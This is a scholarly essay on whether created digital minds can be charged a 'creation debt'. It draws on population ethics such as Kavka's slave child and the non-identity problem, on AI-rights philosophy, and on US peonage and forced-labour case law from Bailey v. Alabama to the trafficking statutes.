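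Some legal systems require adults to support poor parents. In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeals court held a man liable under such a law for about $93,000 of his mother's nursing-home bill. The law exempts children who can't afford to pay and those whose parents abandoned them for ten years of their childhood. The amount owed does not depend on what the child cost to raise, so even a child whose upbringing was expensive may owe nothing if the parents never need help.

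The main obstacle to using filial duty as a model for a creation debt is that, even on the views that demand the most of children, what they owe depends on a relationship with particular parents. A father cannot sell his daughter's gratitude to a bank, and a parent who raised a child in order to be repaid would have a weaker claim to her gratitude than one who did so out of love. Simon Keller's "Four Theories of Filial Duty" (2006) explains these duties by the special goods that parents and children can give only to each other, such as a shared life over many years. An investor who paid for a scan and has never spoken to the copy provides no such goods. A person who paid for her own copy and stayed close to it would have a stronger claim to its help in hard times, though still not to a fixed sum.

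### Benefits accepted later

The strongest argument for some charge is that a person can accept a benefit after receiving it. If a builder repairs the wrong roof, the owner usually owes nothing. But if she sees him working, knows he expects to be paid and doesn't stop him when she easily could, she has much less reason to object to the bill. Similarly, a grown child might decide that an expensive education was worth the price and agree to pay for it.

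Accepting a benefit can create a debt only if the recipient could have refused it without undue hardship. A digital mind can't hand back its creation except by ceasing to exist, so its continuing to run does not show that it has accepted the debt. Its stated agreement is also weak evidence if its creator shaped its wishes or controls the hardware it runs on.

The mind can, however, accept many things that come after its creation. Suppose the creator pays for the scan and for a year on a rented machine. At the end of the year, the mind may buy its own machine, pay for extra training or move to a cheaper host. If it chooses to buy a machine when it could have run somewhere else, a loan for the purchase is an ordinary debt. The creator could fairly charge the going price of the machine, just as the Arkansas surgeons could charge a reasonable fee, but the mind's talent would not justify a higher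 price. Interest would start when the mind agreed to buy.

The scan or the original training run is different, because the creator ordered it before there was anyone to accept or refuse. In the earlier example, each of a million copies began owing $120,000 for the scan. Under the usual rule on unrequested benefits, they would owe none of this, and the creator would have to recover the cost another way, such as by selling goods or services to willing customers. A creator who still wanted to bill the copies would have to argue that existence itself is a benefit they can be made to pay for.

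## Kavka's slave child and the claim that a debtor's life beats no life

Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a couple who have a child only because a wealthy man will pay them $50,000 for it. They must hand over the baby at birth to be his slave, and the contract leaves them no way, legal or illegal, to free the child afterwards. As Kazez recounts in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), the couple want the money for a yacht. The child suffers as a slave, but his life is still worth living and he does not wish he had never been born.

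Kavka called the couple's conduct outrageous, and few people disagree, but it is harder to say what they did wrong. If they had turned the offer down, the child would never have existed, so they can claim to have done him a favour. A creditor can likewise tell an indebted digital mind that it would not have been made without the loan, and that a life with a debt is better than no life.

### The non-identity problem

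The couple could have refused the money and had a free child, but it would almost certainly have been a different child. Which sperm cell reaches the egg depends on the exact moment of conception, so almost any change of plan changes who is born. Kavka called this the precariousness of existence. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

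An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out the difficulty as a conflict between three beliefs:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse for someone who exists or will exist. In Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone".
2. Giving a person a life worth living does not make things worse for him if he could not have had a better one.
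3. The couple did wrong.

These claims cannot all be true. Most philosophers give up the rule that a wrong act must make somebody worse off, but a good replacement is hard to find. If only total well-being matters, for example, the best future may be a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A lender could use the same reasoning to defend filling a data centre with copies whose lives barely meet that standard.

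Courts face the same problem in "wrongful life" suits, in which a child with a serious genetic disorder sues the doctors who failed to warn its parents. If warned, the parents would have had a different child or none. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts have rejected these claims, because a negligence claim requires showing that the child is worse off than it would otherwise have been. A creator could use the same defence against a copy that sued over its debt.

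### The lender's argument

In full, the defence of a creation debt runs as follows.

1. Nobody would have paid to create this copy without the prospect of repayment.
2. The copy has a life worth living even after it makes its repayments.
3. The loan and the life come together, so the copy is no worse off than if it had never existed.
4. An arrangement that leaves nobody worse off wrongs nobody.
5. The lender may therefore create the copy in debt and collect the money.

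Someone might have paid to create the copy even without repayment. An employer might have bought the hardware to get a skilled worker, or an original might have wanted a copy for company. The copy can't easily check, because the decision was made before it existed, and the lender has an obvious interest in saying that no one would have paid.

Kavka's slave child has a life worth living, so an argument that permits a $20,000 debt because the debtor's life is worth living also permits lifelong slavery. Someone who wants to defend the debt but not the slavery needs a further principle.

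The comparison with never existing is also less useful to lenders than it looks. The philosopher David Heyd thinks nobody can meaningfully compare a person's well-being with her well-being had she never existed. If so, the lender can't claim that creation left the copy better off, any more than the copy can complain that it was left worse off. Parfit (2017) held, by contrast, that a life worth living benefits the person who lives it, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. That would give the lender a benefit to point to. But Parfit used the idea to explain how a choice can be wrong without being worse for anyone, since creating a person with a worse life gives a smaller benefit than creating one with a better life. A copy created without a debt would have received the larger benefit.

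### Boonin's defence of the couple

Some philosophers accept that the couple did nothing wrong. David Boonin argues for this in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), provided the resulting life is worth living. He thinks people resist the conclusion because such cases are unusual. When someone has a hard life that another person could have prevented, that person has nearly always made him worse off. People struggle to keep in mind that the couple did not make the slave child worse off, so they react as if the couple had enslaved a child who would otherwise have been free.

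The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have been well aware of the distinction since Parfit and still think these choices are wrong. That counts against Boonin's explanation, though not decisively, since an intuition can persist after it has been explained, as an optical illusion does. His explanation is more plausible for debt than for slavery. Nearly every debtor in history existed before the debt and would have been richer without it, so people may distrust creation debts partly out of habit.

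Boonin's view also avoids a difficult question that its critics face. If a hundred copies each repay $20,000 and are glad to be alive, a critic has to explain why creating them was worse than leaving the machines switched off, which would have wronged no one.

Asking whether the creator could justify her choice to the person she created does not clearly answer the claim that a debtor's life beats no life. The philosopher Corey Katz describes Wilma, who could take a pill every day for two months before conceiving to avoid an unusually high risk of having a blind child. She decides not to because it is inconvenient, and has a blind daughter, Pebbles. Pebbles would not exist if Wilma had waited, so she might reasonably accept that as a justification. Katz concludes that this way of understanding wrongs between people cannot solve the problem by itself.

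But even if Boonin is right that the couple did nothing wrong by creating the child, it doesn't follow that the buyer may keep the child as a slave.

### Unfair bargains that benefit both sides

Someone can gain from a deal and still have a complaint about its terms. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, builds on the work of Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher who studied exploitation that leaves both parties better off. Exploitation is usually defined as taking unfair advantage of someone. In Wertheimer's example, a doctor exploits a patient by charging her more than a fair price for a life-saving operation, even though she gains more from it than he does.

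The main defence of such bargains is what Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim. On this view, if one person has no duty to deal with another, a deal between them can't be worse than no deal as long as both benefit, both consent and nobody else suffers. A lender has no duty to create a copy, so creating one on harsh terms seems no worse than creating none.

One objection is that a husband who leaves all the housework to his wife cannot excuse himself by saying that she prefers this marriage to none. Nobody has to marry, but people who do should share the housework. Wertheimer explained that working together creates a gain, which he called a social surplus, and that the question of how to divide it fairly arises only once the relationship exists. Parfit made a similar point about rescue. A passer-by may refuse to save a stranger's arms if doing so would require a very great sacrifice, but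 if he decides to help anyway, he must save both arms if that is as easy as saving one.

The nonworseness claim also assumes consent, which a copy has not given. A lender can say only that the copy would have agreed, or that its original did. Kavka gave little weight to imagined agreement in the slave child case. He compared the couple to someone who finds water in a drought and sells it at an extortionate price. Thirsty people would agree to pay, but only because they have no choice.

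Supporters of the claim can argue more strongly that banning harsh terms sometimes hurts the people the ban is meant to protect. A law against overcharging may lead a doctor to refuse an operation, so that the patient dies, and a minimum wage can shut some people out of work. This is a serious worry when the people concerned already exist. A law against harsh creation debts may reduce the number of worthwhile lives, which matters on some theories, but it leaves no uncreated copy sick or unemployed.

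Wertheimer suggested the competitive market price as a rough test of fairness, because at that price neither side profits from a special weakness in the other's position. Kavka's couple fail this test because they can "sell" existence to any of countless possible children, while each child can get it only from them. Rendall imagines that children could also choose among parents, and thinks they would easily find some who wouldn't sell them into slavery. He considers the objection that possible children might also compete with each other by offering their freedom in exchange for being born, and replies that most parents don't want that from their children.

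A commercial lender does want repayments, so this answer gives a copy less protection. The price depends on whether lenders or copies have to compete. If several lenders bid to finance one particular copy, the price falls towards the cost of its hardware. If one lender can choose among thousands of scans, it can demand nearly everything the copy earns above its minimum. A fair market price has to mean the price when lenders compete for the copy, and a real market may not produce that competition.

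Rendall also describes a poor couple who have a daughter knowing that she will have to work from age fourteen to support the family. He finds nothing wrong with this if they meet her basic needs, but he would say they were exploiting her if they spent her wages on luxuries. By the same reasoning, a lender who needs repayment to break even has a better case than one who charges ten times the cost on the grounds that the copy would still rather exist.

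### Creating someone merely as a means

Kavka also extended Immanuel Kant's rule against using people merely as means, so that it forbids creating them merely as means. The couple break this extended rule because they want the child only for the money they will get by selling him. Parfit objected that the rule doesn't explain why burying nuclear waste or using up resources is wrong, because people who do these things aren't using future people. That is a problem for a general theory, but it matters little here because a lender clearly uses the copy.

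Kavka's principle forbids creating someone merely as a means, so it allows mixed motives. Many parents have had children partly for help on the farm and have also loved them. If a lender who wants its money back also set aside savings for the copy, protected enough of the copy's income for a decent life and ended the debt on a fixed date, it would be hard to say that the lender had treated the copy only as a source of payments. A lender who designed the loan to take everything above the minimum could not use this defence, even if the copy enjoyed its life.

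Others say that the couple violated the child's right not to be born a slave. An act can wrong someone even if it also benefits them. James Woodward compares the couple to an airline agent who refuses to sell a ticket to a man called Smith because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent has still wronged him.

Parfit doubted that an act could violate a person's right in any important way if the person would not regret the act. The child might be said to waive the right, much as we assume an unconscious patient would accept emergency heart surgery. David Velleman replied that being glad to have been born is not the same as giving up one's birthright. Similarly, a copy could be glad to exist and still dispute the debt for its creation.

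Rendall compares such waivers to those tenants might make in a housing shortage, with ten flats and a thousand applicants. If tenants can waive their right to a habitable flat, landlords will choose those who do. Each successful tenant may be glad she could waive it, because otherwise someone else would have got the flat. But tenants as a group end up with worse housing. Minimum loan terms that no original can waive would protect copies from the same pressure.

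The appeal to rights is less convincing when the parents are slaves themselves and cannot escape. Any child they have will be born a slave, and its right to freedom will be violated, but it seems harsh to say that they wrong the child by having it. An argument from exploitation avoids that conclusion, because the slave owner takes unfair advantage of the child and the parents do not.

### Shiffrin on burdens that nobody asked for

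Seana Shiffrin challenges the idea that a large enough benefit makes up for a burden. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she imagines a rich man who drops gold from the sky onto people he has no other way of reaching. Most are unhurt, but one piece breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be glad of the gold on balance, but the rich man has still harmed him and owes him an apology and medical costs.

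Shiffrin distinguishes preventing harm from providing what she calls a pure benefit. A surgeon may break an unconscious patient's arm if that is the only way to save her life, but not to give her a better memory. Creating someone does not rescue her from anything, so on this view it is a pure benefit that comes with burdens. Her creator may owe her something for imposing them.

A lender who charges a digital mind for its own creation is like a rich man who drops gold on someone, breaks their arm and then bills them for the gold. The bill is a burden on top of the injury, and he sends it for his own benefit.

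The main difficulty with Shiffrin's argument is that it also applies to ordinary parents, since everyone suffers and nobody asks to be born. She accepts that having children is morally more doubtful than people usually assume, but she does not conclude that they should stop. Critics also question whether an act can harm someone if it gives her the best life she could have had. But a lender cannot easily use the comparison with parents as a defense, because the debt exists only because the lender imposed it, while illness and grief are part of any human life.

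### What creators owe

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discuss a version of the lender's argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They imagine a robot with a humanlike mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. Its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he calls it ungrateful and says it owes him its life.

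Schwitzgebel and Garza answer with the example of a couple who give their son nine happy years and then painlessly kill him because they would rather buy a boat. The couple would not have had him unless they had been free to do this, and his short life was worth living, but nobody thinks that excuses them. They conclude that creators owe more to the minds they make than to strangers, because creators are responsible for those minds' existence and, to a large extent, their happiness.

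If this is right, some of what a creator spends on a new mind fulfills a duty, like a parent's spending on necessities, and the creator can't charge the mind for it. The duty might cover, for example, a safe place to run and enough money to reach the first pay day, but it would be less likely to cover expensive extra training that the mind later asked for. An outside lender who paid for the copy knowing what the money was for would presumably share the duty. The same limits would apply to anyone who later bought the debt.

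In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) apply similar concerns to unpaid work by AI systems. They imagine Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. A company trains her, repeatedly erases her memory, copies her and sells the copies' labour. She gets no wages. The company might say that her life is good on balance and that, realistically, it would otherwise not have created her.

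Bradley and Saad give three replies. First, companies in a competitive market would probably not provide enough good experiences to outweigh the harm. Second, even enough good experiences would not excuse the wrong. In an example they take from Schwitzgebel, someone who has helped a colleague get a large pay rise would still be wrong to steal $1,000 from her. Third, benefits to later Emmas don't help the many earlier ones that the company has deleted.

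They also don't think the company could make the arrangement fair just by paying the market wage into an account in Emma's name. She has had no proper chance to look for other work, probably hasn't given informed consent and can't readily spend the money. Crediting her wages against a debt would have the same problem, because she would still be unable to leave even if the sums were correct.

The company could also train Emma to want the work. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to dive joyfully into the sun for science. They argue that creating Sun Probe for a trivial mission would be wrong, because it would then lack self-respect, and that such minds should have the chance to reconsider their values. Bradley and Saad add that Emma could not have consented in advance to the training that produced her consent, and the same would be true of a mind trained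 to be cheerful about its debt.

Emma suffers so many other wrongs, including deception and millions of subjective years in training, that we can learn little from her case about milder arrangements. Most of these objections don't apply to an indebted copy that remembers its own life, chooses its employer and controls its bank account, though it would still be paying for its own creation, which it never requested.

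### Collecting comes later

The lender uses a justification for creating the copy to justify collecting the money, but these are separate acts. Before the copy exists, the choice is between a life with a debt and no life. Three years later, when a $5,000 payment is due, the copy already exists, and the choice is whether to leave it $5,000 worse off by collecting. Forgiving the payment would not undo the copy's creation, and switching the copy off would kill it, not return it to never having existed.

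This gap is easy to miss in Kavka's case because the couple can do nothing more for the child once they have signed the contract. The master, however, can free him at any time and chooses not to. The child can therefore object to being kept as a slave, even if he has no complaint about being conceived.

A lender will reply that creating a copy and collecting its debt can't be separated in practice. If courts cancelled copies' debts as soon as the copies woke up, lenders would foresee it and stop lending, and later copies would never exist.

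The effect on future lending does matter, and ordinary credit depends on it too. Making a borrower repay a mortgage also leaves her worse off at the time. But she owes the money because she borrowed it, not because enforcing her debt encourages banks to lend to others. A new copy has made no promise of its own, and whether its original's promise binds it depends on what kind of successor it is. If no promise binds it, the lender is asking it to pay so that other copies can be created. That might justify a tax on everyone who gained from the practice, but it does not explain why this copy owes this lender.

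If the reply were enough on its own, it would also justify any treatment that a creator made a condition of creating someone, as long as the life as a whole was worth living. The couple who wanted a boat would not have had their son if the law had prevented them from killing him at nine, and Kavka's buyer would not have paid for a child he had to free at eighteen.

The need to attract lenders justifies, at most, letting them collect enough to make them willing to lend. Suppose a copy costs $20,000, including a normal return, and one copy in five never pays anything. A lender breaks even by collecting $25,000 from each of the others. A law that capped repayments at that amount would not stop the lending, so the lender cannot defend a charge of $100,000 by saying that the copy would not exist without that charge.

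A lender could make the loan more like Kavka's irrevocable contract by giving up its own power to forgive the debt, perhaps with software that deducts the payments automatically. However, whoever runs the software could still turn it off, and a legislature would still have to decide whether to allow the arrangement.

### The same copy without the debt

A copy also differs from Kavka's slave child because the same copy could have been created without the debt. If the couple had not agreed to sell their child, they would have conceived at a different time and had a different child. An engineer with a saved scan can start it on the same machine at the same moment whether or not anyone has recorded a debt.

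The philosopher Melinda Roberts argues that even Kavka's child could have been born free. The couple could physically have refused the contract and still conceived at exactly the moment they did. That was very unlikely, but before they chose, it was just as unlikely that accepting the contract would produce this particular child. Roberts concludes that they did make him worse off, because what matters is the best life they could have given him, not what they would otherwise have done. Similarly, someone who shoots a man in the arm has harmed him even if she would otherwise have shot him in the heart.

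Mark Greene objects that, with such tiny probabilities, the harm is too small to explain why the couple's choice was wrong. His objection has little force for a copy made from a file, because the same starting mind could almost certainly have been created without the debt. There may be some doubt about whether it would be the same mind if the engineer would have started the file on another day or another machine, but the debt can be cancelled without changing either.

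Heyd's language suggests that it would make no difference. He sometimes writes as if creators don't wrong a future child if they could have chosen not to have it, even if they could have given that same child a better life. This is very hard to accept when applied to copies. It would allow an engineer to leave a painful fault in a copy's mind that she could fix with one keystroke, because she could have chosen not to create the copy.

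The lender's better answer is that nobody would have paid to create a copy without a debt. This moves the argument from what was possible to what someone was willing to do. A billionaire who says he would never have created the copy for free is describing his own preferences, and the copy can reply that he could have afforded it. But a small cooperative that can finance a second copy only after the first has repaid its loan could not have given both of them debt-free lives, so its need for repayment comes from its limited resources.

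Even the billionaire had no duty to create anyone, and he might reasonably object to losing $20,000 every time he did. Because a copy could be created without debt, the debt leaves the copy worse off and needs a justification, though one may still be possible.

### Which comparison sets the price

The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. Suppose creating a copy costs $20,000, including the normal return a lender could expect elsewhere. Over its life, the copy could pay up to $200,000 in today's money and still find life worth living.

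| Compared with | Most the lender could take | What the copy keeps above its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No existence | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Existence without debt | Nothing | $200,000 |
| A fair price | $20,000 | $180,000 |

Comparing the copy's life with no existence is a good way to judge whether it would have been better never to create the copy. It is a poor way to set a price, because it lets the lender take the entire gain from a life that the copy has to live and work through. It is also the wrong comparison for debt collection, because the copy already exists by then.

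Comparing the copy with a debt-free version of itself measures what the debt costs it. But this comparison cannot settle the matter either, because it makes every payment look like a loss, including payments for a better machine that the copy chose to buy.

A fair price is the best of the three for deciding how much a lender may charge, if it is based on the cost of creation, not on the most the copy could pay. It does not guarantee a decent life. If competition between copies drives wages down until each can pay only $20,000 above its minimum, a lender charging a fair price will take all of it. Rendall treats leaving people enough and leaving them their fair share as separate duties, and gives priority to leaving them enough. On that ordering, the lender would have to accept less than its costs or not create the copy.

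A fair price only limits how much the copy can owe. The debt must already have some other basis, such as the copy's free agreement after it wakes. The fact that the copy would not otherwise exist is not an agreement and does not by itself entitle the lender to repayment.

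## Peonage law: valid debts, forbidden compulsion

A copy might wake up, take advice and freely agree to work off its creation cost, then want to stop a year later. Under settled American law, a human worker in this position can owe a valid debt and the creditor can sue her for the money, but nobody may force her to work it off, even if she agreed to.

The rule against forcing people to work off a debt has two sources. The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The Peonage Act of 1867 abolished a system found in New Mexico, in which people had to work for a master until they had paid off their debt to him. The Act also voids any state law or custom that upholds "the voluntary or involuntary service or labor of any persons as peons" to pay a debt. Because it covers "voluntary" service, the Act also protects people who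 signed a contract to do the work.

The amendment took its wording from a 1787 ordinance for the Northwest Territory, which included the land that became Indiana. In 1821 Indiana's Supreme Court freed a Black woman who had signed an indenture for twenty years. The judges concluded that her service was no longer voluntary because she had asked the court to release her, although she had agreed to it at first.

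In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court defined peonage as compulsory service based on a debt to the master. A peon has to work until he has paid, whereas a person who voluntarily works off a debt can stop at any time, though he may then owe damages for breaking his contract. Samuel Clyatt had travelled from Georgia to Florida, had Will Gordon and Mose Ridley arrested for larceny, and taken them back to work out a debt. The Court held that the Peonage Act of 1867 applied to private persons, whether or not state law sanctioned the peonage. It still overturned his four-year sentence, because prosecutors had charged him with returning the men to peonage but had not shown that they had been peons before.

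### Lonzo Bailey's fifteen dollars

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). In December 1907, Lonzo Bailey signed a contract to do farm work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15, which he would repay over the year, without interest, through a $1.25 deduction from each month's wages. Bailey worked through January and a few days of February, then left without repaying the money, and nobody at his trial explained why.

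A jury convicted him of defrauding his employer, to whom he owed the equivalent of about five weeks' wages. The court fined him $30 plus costs. If he did not pay, he would have to do 20 days' hard labour for the fine and 116 days for the costs, about four and a half months in total.

Alabama's law had originally required prosecutors to prove that a worker intended to cheat his employer. This was difficult, so in 1903 the legislature made it prima facie evidence of fraud for a worker to leave without just cause and not repay his advance. Such evidence is enough for a conviction unless the accused rebuts it. Bailey had little chance of doing so. Only he and the company's manager had been present when he signed, and Alabama's courts did not let defendants testify about intentions they had kept to themselves.

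Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, argued that a jury could convict Bailey just by finding that he had broken a contract and had not paid a debt. The law also did not punish a worker who repaid the money or worked it off, even if he had meant to cheat his employer at the start. Hughes concluded that the law's effect was to keep debtors at work.

Alabama could not have let the company seize Bailey and hold him until he had worked off the $15, nor could it have sent police to bring him back. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the threat of prison compels a worker just as effectively as a guard does, so the state could not use that threat either. The contract Bailey signed made him liable for the company's loss, but it did not allow anyone to force him to work. Otherwise, employers could have evaded the ban on forced labour by paying every worker an advance and drawing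 up a contract.

Hughes declined to take into account that Bailey was Black, which is hard to accept given the history. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama* explains that Southern states used several methods, including vagrancy laws, to force poor Black workers into labour after the Civil War. In *State Power and the Construction of Contractual Freedom*, the law professor Zatz considers the case to be about race, although the Court denied it.

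### Holmes's dissent

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought Alabama had done nothing forbidden. In his view, breaking a contract without an excuse is wrong, and adding a fine to the worker's liability for damages only gives him a stronger motive to do right. He reasoned that if the state may fine the worker, it may imprison him for not paying and make him work in prison, because the amendment allows forced labour as punishment for a crime. Holmes admitted that fear of prison might keep a man at a job he wanted to leave, but he did not think a law was objectionable because it was effective. He thought the state should prohibit labour contracts of this kind if they were unfair, but if they were fair, he saw no reason why it "should not throw its weight on the side of performance."

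He also denied that Alabama was punishing mere breach of contract. In his view, the crime was taking money under a false promise to work, and a jury could decide whether leaving early was good evidence that the promise had been false. He thought a worker with a real excuse could usually point to something outside his own mind to prove it.

His point about evidence is weak, since Bailey had worked for more than a month and a jury convicted him anyway. His broader point is harder to answer. Damages also put pressure on a worker, and courts routinely award them, so it is not obvious why a harsher penalty for the same breach should turn a fair contract into servitude. One difference is that a worker who owes damages can earn the money anywhere, whereas Bailey, if he couldn't repay the advance, could avoid prison only by working for the company he had left.

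### A fine that grew into a longer contract

Alabama also allowed employers to obtain a debtor's labour through the criminal courts. If someone convicted of a minor crime could not pay his fine and court costs, an employer could pay them for him. In return, the convict signed a contract in court to work until he had repaid the employer. If he left early without a good excuse, he committed a new crime and owed new costs, which another employer could then pay.

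The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1914) describes how this worked for two men. Ed Rivers was convicted of petty larceny in May 1910, and J. A. Reynolds paid his $15 fine and $43.75 in costs. Rivers worked on Reynolds's plantation for about a month, then refused to continue. Reynolds had him arrested, and a court fined Rivers one cent plus $87.05 in costs. G. W. Broughton paid this second bill and took over Rivers's labour. Broughton had a similar contract with E. W. Fields, who had sold mortgaged property.

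The table compares the contracts with the hard labour that the county could have imposed instead, calculated from the rates in Alabama's code.

| Contract | Fine and costs | Hard labour for the county | Work for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers and Reynolds | $58.75 | 68 days | 9 months 24 days |
| Rivers and Broughton | $87.06 | about 126 days | 14 months 15 days |
| Fields and Broughton | $119.70 | about 113 days | 19 months 29 days |

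The county credited a prisoner with 75 cents towards his costs for each day he worked. The employers credited $6 a month plus board, lodging and clothing, so the same debt took several times as long to clear. The debt carried no interest. Rivers owed more after his second conviction because the court charged him for the proceedings against him, and the same could have happened again each time he left an employer.

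The employers' lawyers argued that a convict under such a contract was "practically a free man", reminded of his conviction only when his employer withheld his pay each month. They also relied on Alabama decisions that treated the employer as having taken over the state's right to punish. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The state could have made Rivers work as punishment, but once Reynolds had paid the fine, Rivers owed a private debt on terms the two men had negotiated. The Court held that the arrangement was peonage because the threat of another arrest kept Rivers "chained to an ever-turning wheel of servitude".

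Holmes agreed with the result this time. He still believed that a state could make it a crime to break a reasonable labour contract. But he thought "impulsive people with little intelligence or foresight" would accept anything that relieved their present pain, and that Alabama's lawmakers must have expected the increasingly long contracts that followed. His description of the debtors is condescending, and the problem does not depend on their intelligence, since a careful person might also agree to another year of labour to avoid immediate jail. A digital mind that could not pay for its hardware would be under similar pressure to accept a longer term.

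### The right to quit

Similar laws survived in other states for decades after *Bailey*. The Supreme Court struck down Georgia's in 1942 and Florida's in 1944. The Florida case, *Pollock v. Williams*, concerned Emanuel Pollock, who had left a job after taking a $5 advance. He pleaded guilty to fraud, and the court sentenced him to a $100 fine or 60 days in jail. Florida argued that its presumption of fraud was irrelevant because no jury had used it. The Supreme Court replied that a worker who knows a jury can convict him for an unpaid debt has good reason to plead guilty.

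Justice Robert Jackson's opinion also explained why the right to quit matters. A worker's usual defence against long hours, low pay or bad treatment is to find another employer. If he can't leave, the employer can make the job worse without losing him, and there is "no power below to redress and no incentive above to relieve" harsh conditions.

This gives a better answer to Holmes than *Bailey* did. Holmes assumed that a state could tell fair contracts from unfair ones and enforce only the fair ones, but a contract that looks fair in December may become intolerable by February under a violent overseer. If the worker has to stay, a court can protect him only by finding out what happened on the farm, whereas a worker who is free to leave can go without convincing anybody.

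A lender can still claim the debt after the worker quits. If Bailey had found another job at $12 a month, he could have repaid the company at the same $1.25 a month. In practice, though, suing a poor labourer for $15 would rarely have been worth the cost, and lenders who can't collect will make fewer advances. The cost of suing workers had also helped to defeat the revival of contract labour after 1864. The ban on peonage therefore harms people who have nothing to offer a lender except their future work, because it makes borrowing harder, but it doesn't harm a digital copy that is never created.

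### From physical force to financial harm

Bailey, Rivers and Pollock all faced prosecution. Employers can pressure workers in many other ways, and the law on which of these count as compulsion has changed.

In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), prosecutors accused a Michigan couple of holding two men with intellectual disabilities in servitude on their dairy farm. The men worked seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day, at first for $15 a week and later for nothing. The couple isolated them and told them not to leave, and prosecutors argued that this had in effect brainwashed them into serving the couple. The Supreme Court ruled that, under the criminal statutes of the time, involuntary servitude required physical force, legal coercion or the threat of either. A victim's disabilities could help show that such a threat had worked, but psychological pressure alone was not enough. The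 majority worried that a broader definition could criminalize parents who kept an adult child in the family business by threatening to withdraw their affection. Justice William Brennan thought the Court's definition left out other methods that could reduce a person to a condition like slavery.

Congress responded with the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, which created a separate crime of forced labour. The crime includes getting someone to work by threatening "serious harm", by abusing the legal process, or through a scheme meant to make her believe that she will suffer serious harm if she stops. A 2008 amendment specified that the harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. It must be serious enough that a reasonable person with the worker's background and in her circumstances would keep working to avoid it.

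Under this definition, a demand for money can itself be compulsion. In *Paguirigan v. Prompt Nursing Employment Agency* (2019), a federal court in New York considered contracts that charged nurses recruited from the Philippines up to $25,000 if they left within three years. The judge found that the charge was a penalty, not a fair estimate of the employer's loss, and that using it to keep the nurses at work violated the trafficking law. An employer may therefore sue for what a worker owes, but it may not inflate the debt to scare her into staying.

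In 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on a narrower question in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. Immigrants held at a detention centre in Colorado had sued its private operator, the GEO Group, claiming that it made them clean common areas under threat of solitary confinement. The Court held that the company could not appeal before trial by arguing that it was acting for the government. The Court did not decide whether the cleaning was forced labour.

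### Exceptions

The most important exception is in the amendment itself, which allows involuntary servitude as punishment for someone convicted of a crime. Under *Bailey* and *Reynolds*, however, a legislature can't turn an unpaid private debt into a crime in order to compel work, and a private employer can't use the exception to enforce a labour contract just because he has paid the worker's fine.

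Courts have also allowed some compulsory public duties, including military service and jury duty. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the Supreme Court upheld a Florida law that required men to work on the roads six days a year, send a substitute or pay $3. None of these duties lets a private lender collect a debt, so they offer little support for forcing a copy to repay its creation cost.

The closest exception for a private employer concerned sailors. In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), the Supreme Court allowed the authorities to arrest merchant seamen who had deserted and return them to their ship. The Court relied mainly on a long tradition of treating sailors differently, and Congress abolished imprisonment for such desertion in 1915. A narrow version of the rule has a practical justification, since a sailor who stops work in a storm may endanger everyone aboard. A digital mind running a hospital's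 power supply might similarly have to stay a few more hours or days to hand over its work safely, but that reason could not justify years of service.

### A digital worker who wants to leave

These laws protect human persons. In 2012, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit claiming that SeaWorld held five orcas in slavery, because the Thirteenth Amendment does not cover animals. No court has extended the amendment to a digital mind, so applying the peonage cases to one means arguing by analogy about how the law should treat it if it counted as a person.

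A creditor could sue the mind for money, subject to the usual rules on wage garnishment and bankruptcy. Limiting the claim to the unpaid cost of creation would be safer than letting the creditor recover the value of the lost work. Suppose a copy costs $20,000 to create, freely agrees to work for four years, produces $7,000 a year above its running costs, and leaves after one year. Ignoring interest, the creditor still has $13,000 of its costs to recover but has lost $21,000 worth of future work. If a court awarded the $21,000, the creditor would receive the whole value of the labour it could not compel, though the copy would still benefit from being able to change employers. A penalty of $60,000 would resemble the charge that kept the nurses in their jobs.

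The right to quit also makes an indenture more like a loan. A mind that promises four years of labour can stop at any time and owe money instead. If its wages rise, it may prefer to leave and pay off the claim early. The creditor would bear the risk of falling wages without keeping all of the gain from rising ones, so it would probably charge more for a fixed term or offer a loan instead.

Refusing to lend to the mind again would normally be lawful. Lenders have no general duty to extend credit, and they may take a broken contract into account. That could change if one company controlled nearly all the lending and hardware. A threat to cut off all credit might then be serious enough to make a reasonable mind keep working, especially if it needed a loan to pay for its next month of computing.

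Threatening to stop a digital mind's hardware unless it keeps working is a clear case of compulsion. Pausing a mind so that it can't move or act is at least as severe as locking a person in a room, and stopping it permanently may amount to killing it. Even the narrow test in *Kozminski* covers threats of physical restraint or injury. Slowing the mind down to punish it for resigning should also count as compulsion.

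The case is harder when a mind quits, loses its income and can no longer pay for its machine. A landlord may evict a tenant who stopped paying rent because she left her job, and the owner of a machine also has a legitimate interest in being paid. But if the owner would shut off the machine even if the mind found another job and paid the same rent, the owner is using the hardware to control the mind's labour. The mind must also be able to take its saved state to another host. The trafficking law makes it a crime to confiscate a worker's passport to keep her working, and a creditor that withheld a mind's saved state would have far more power over the mind than a passport gives an employer over a worker.

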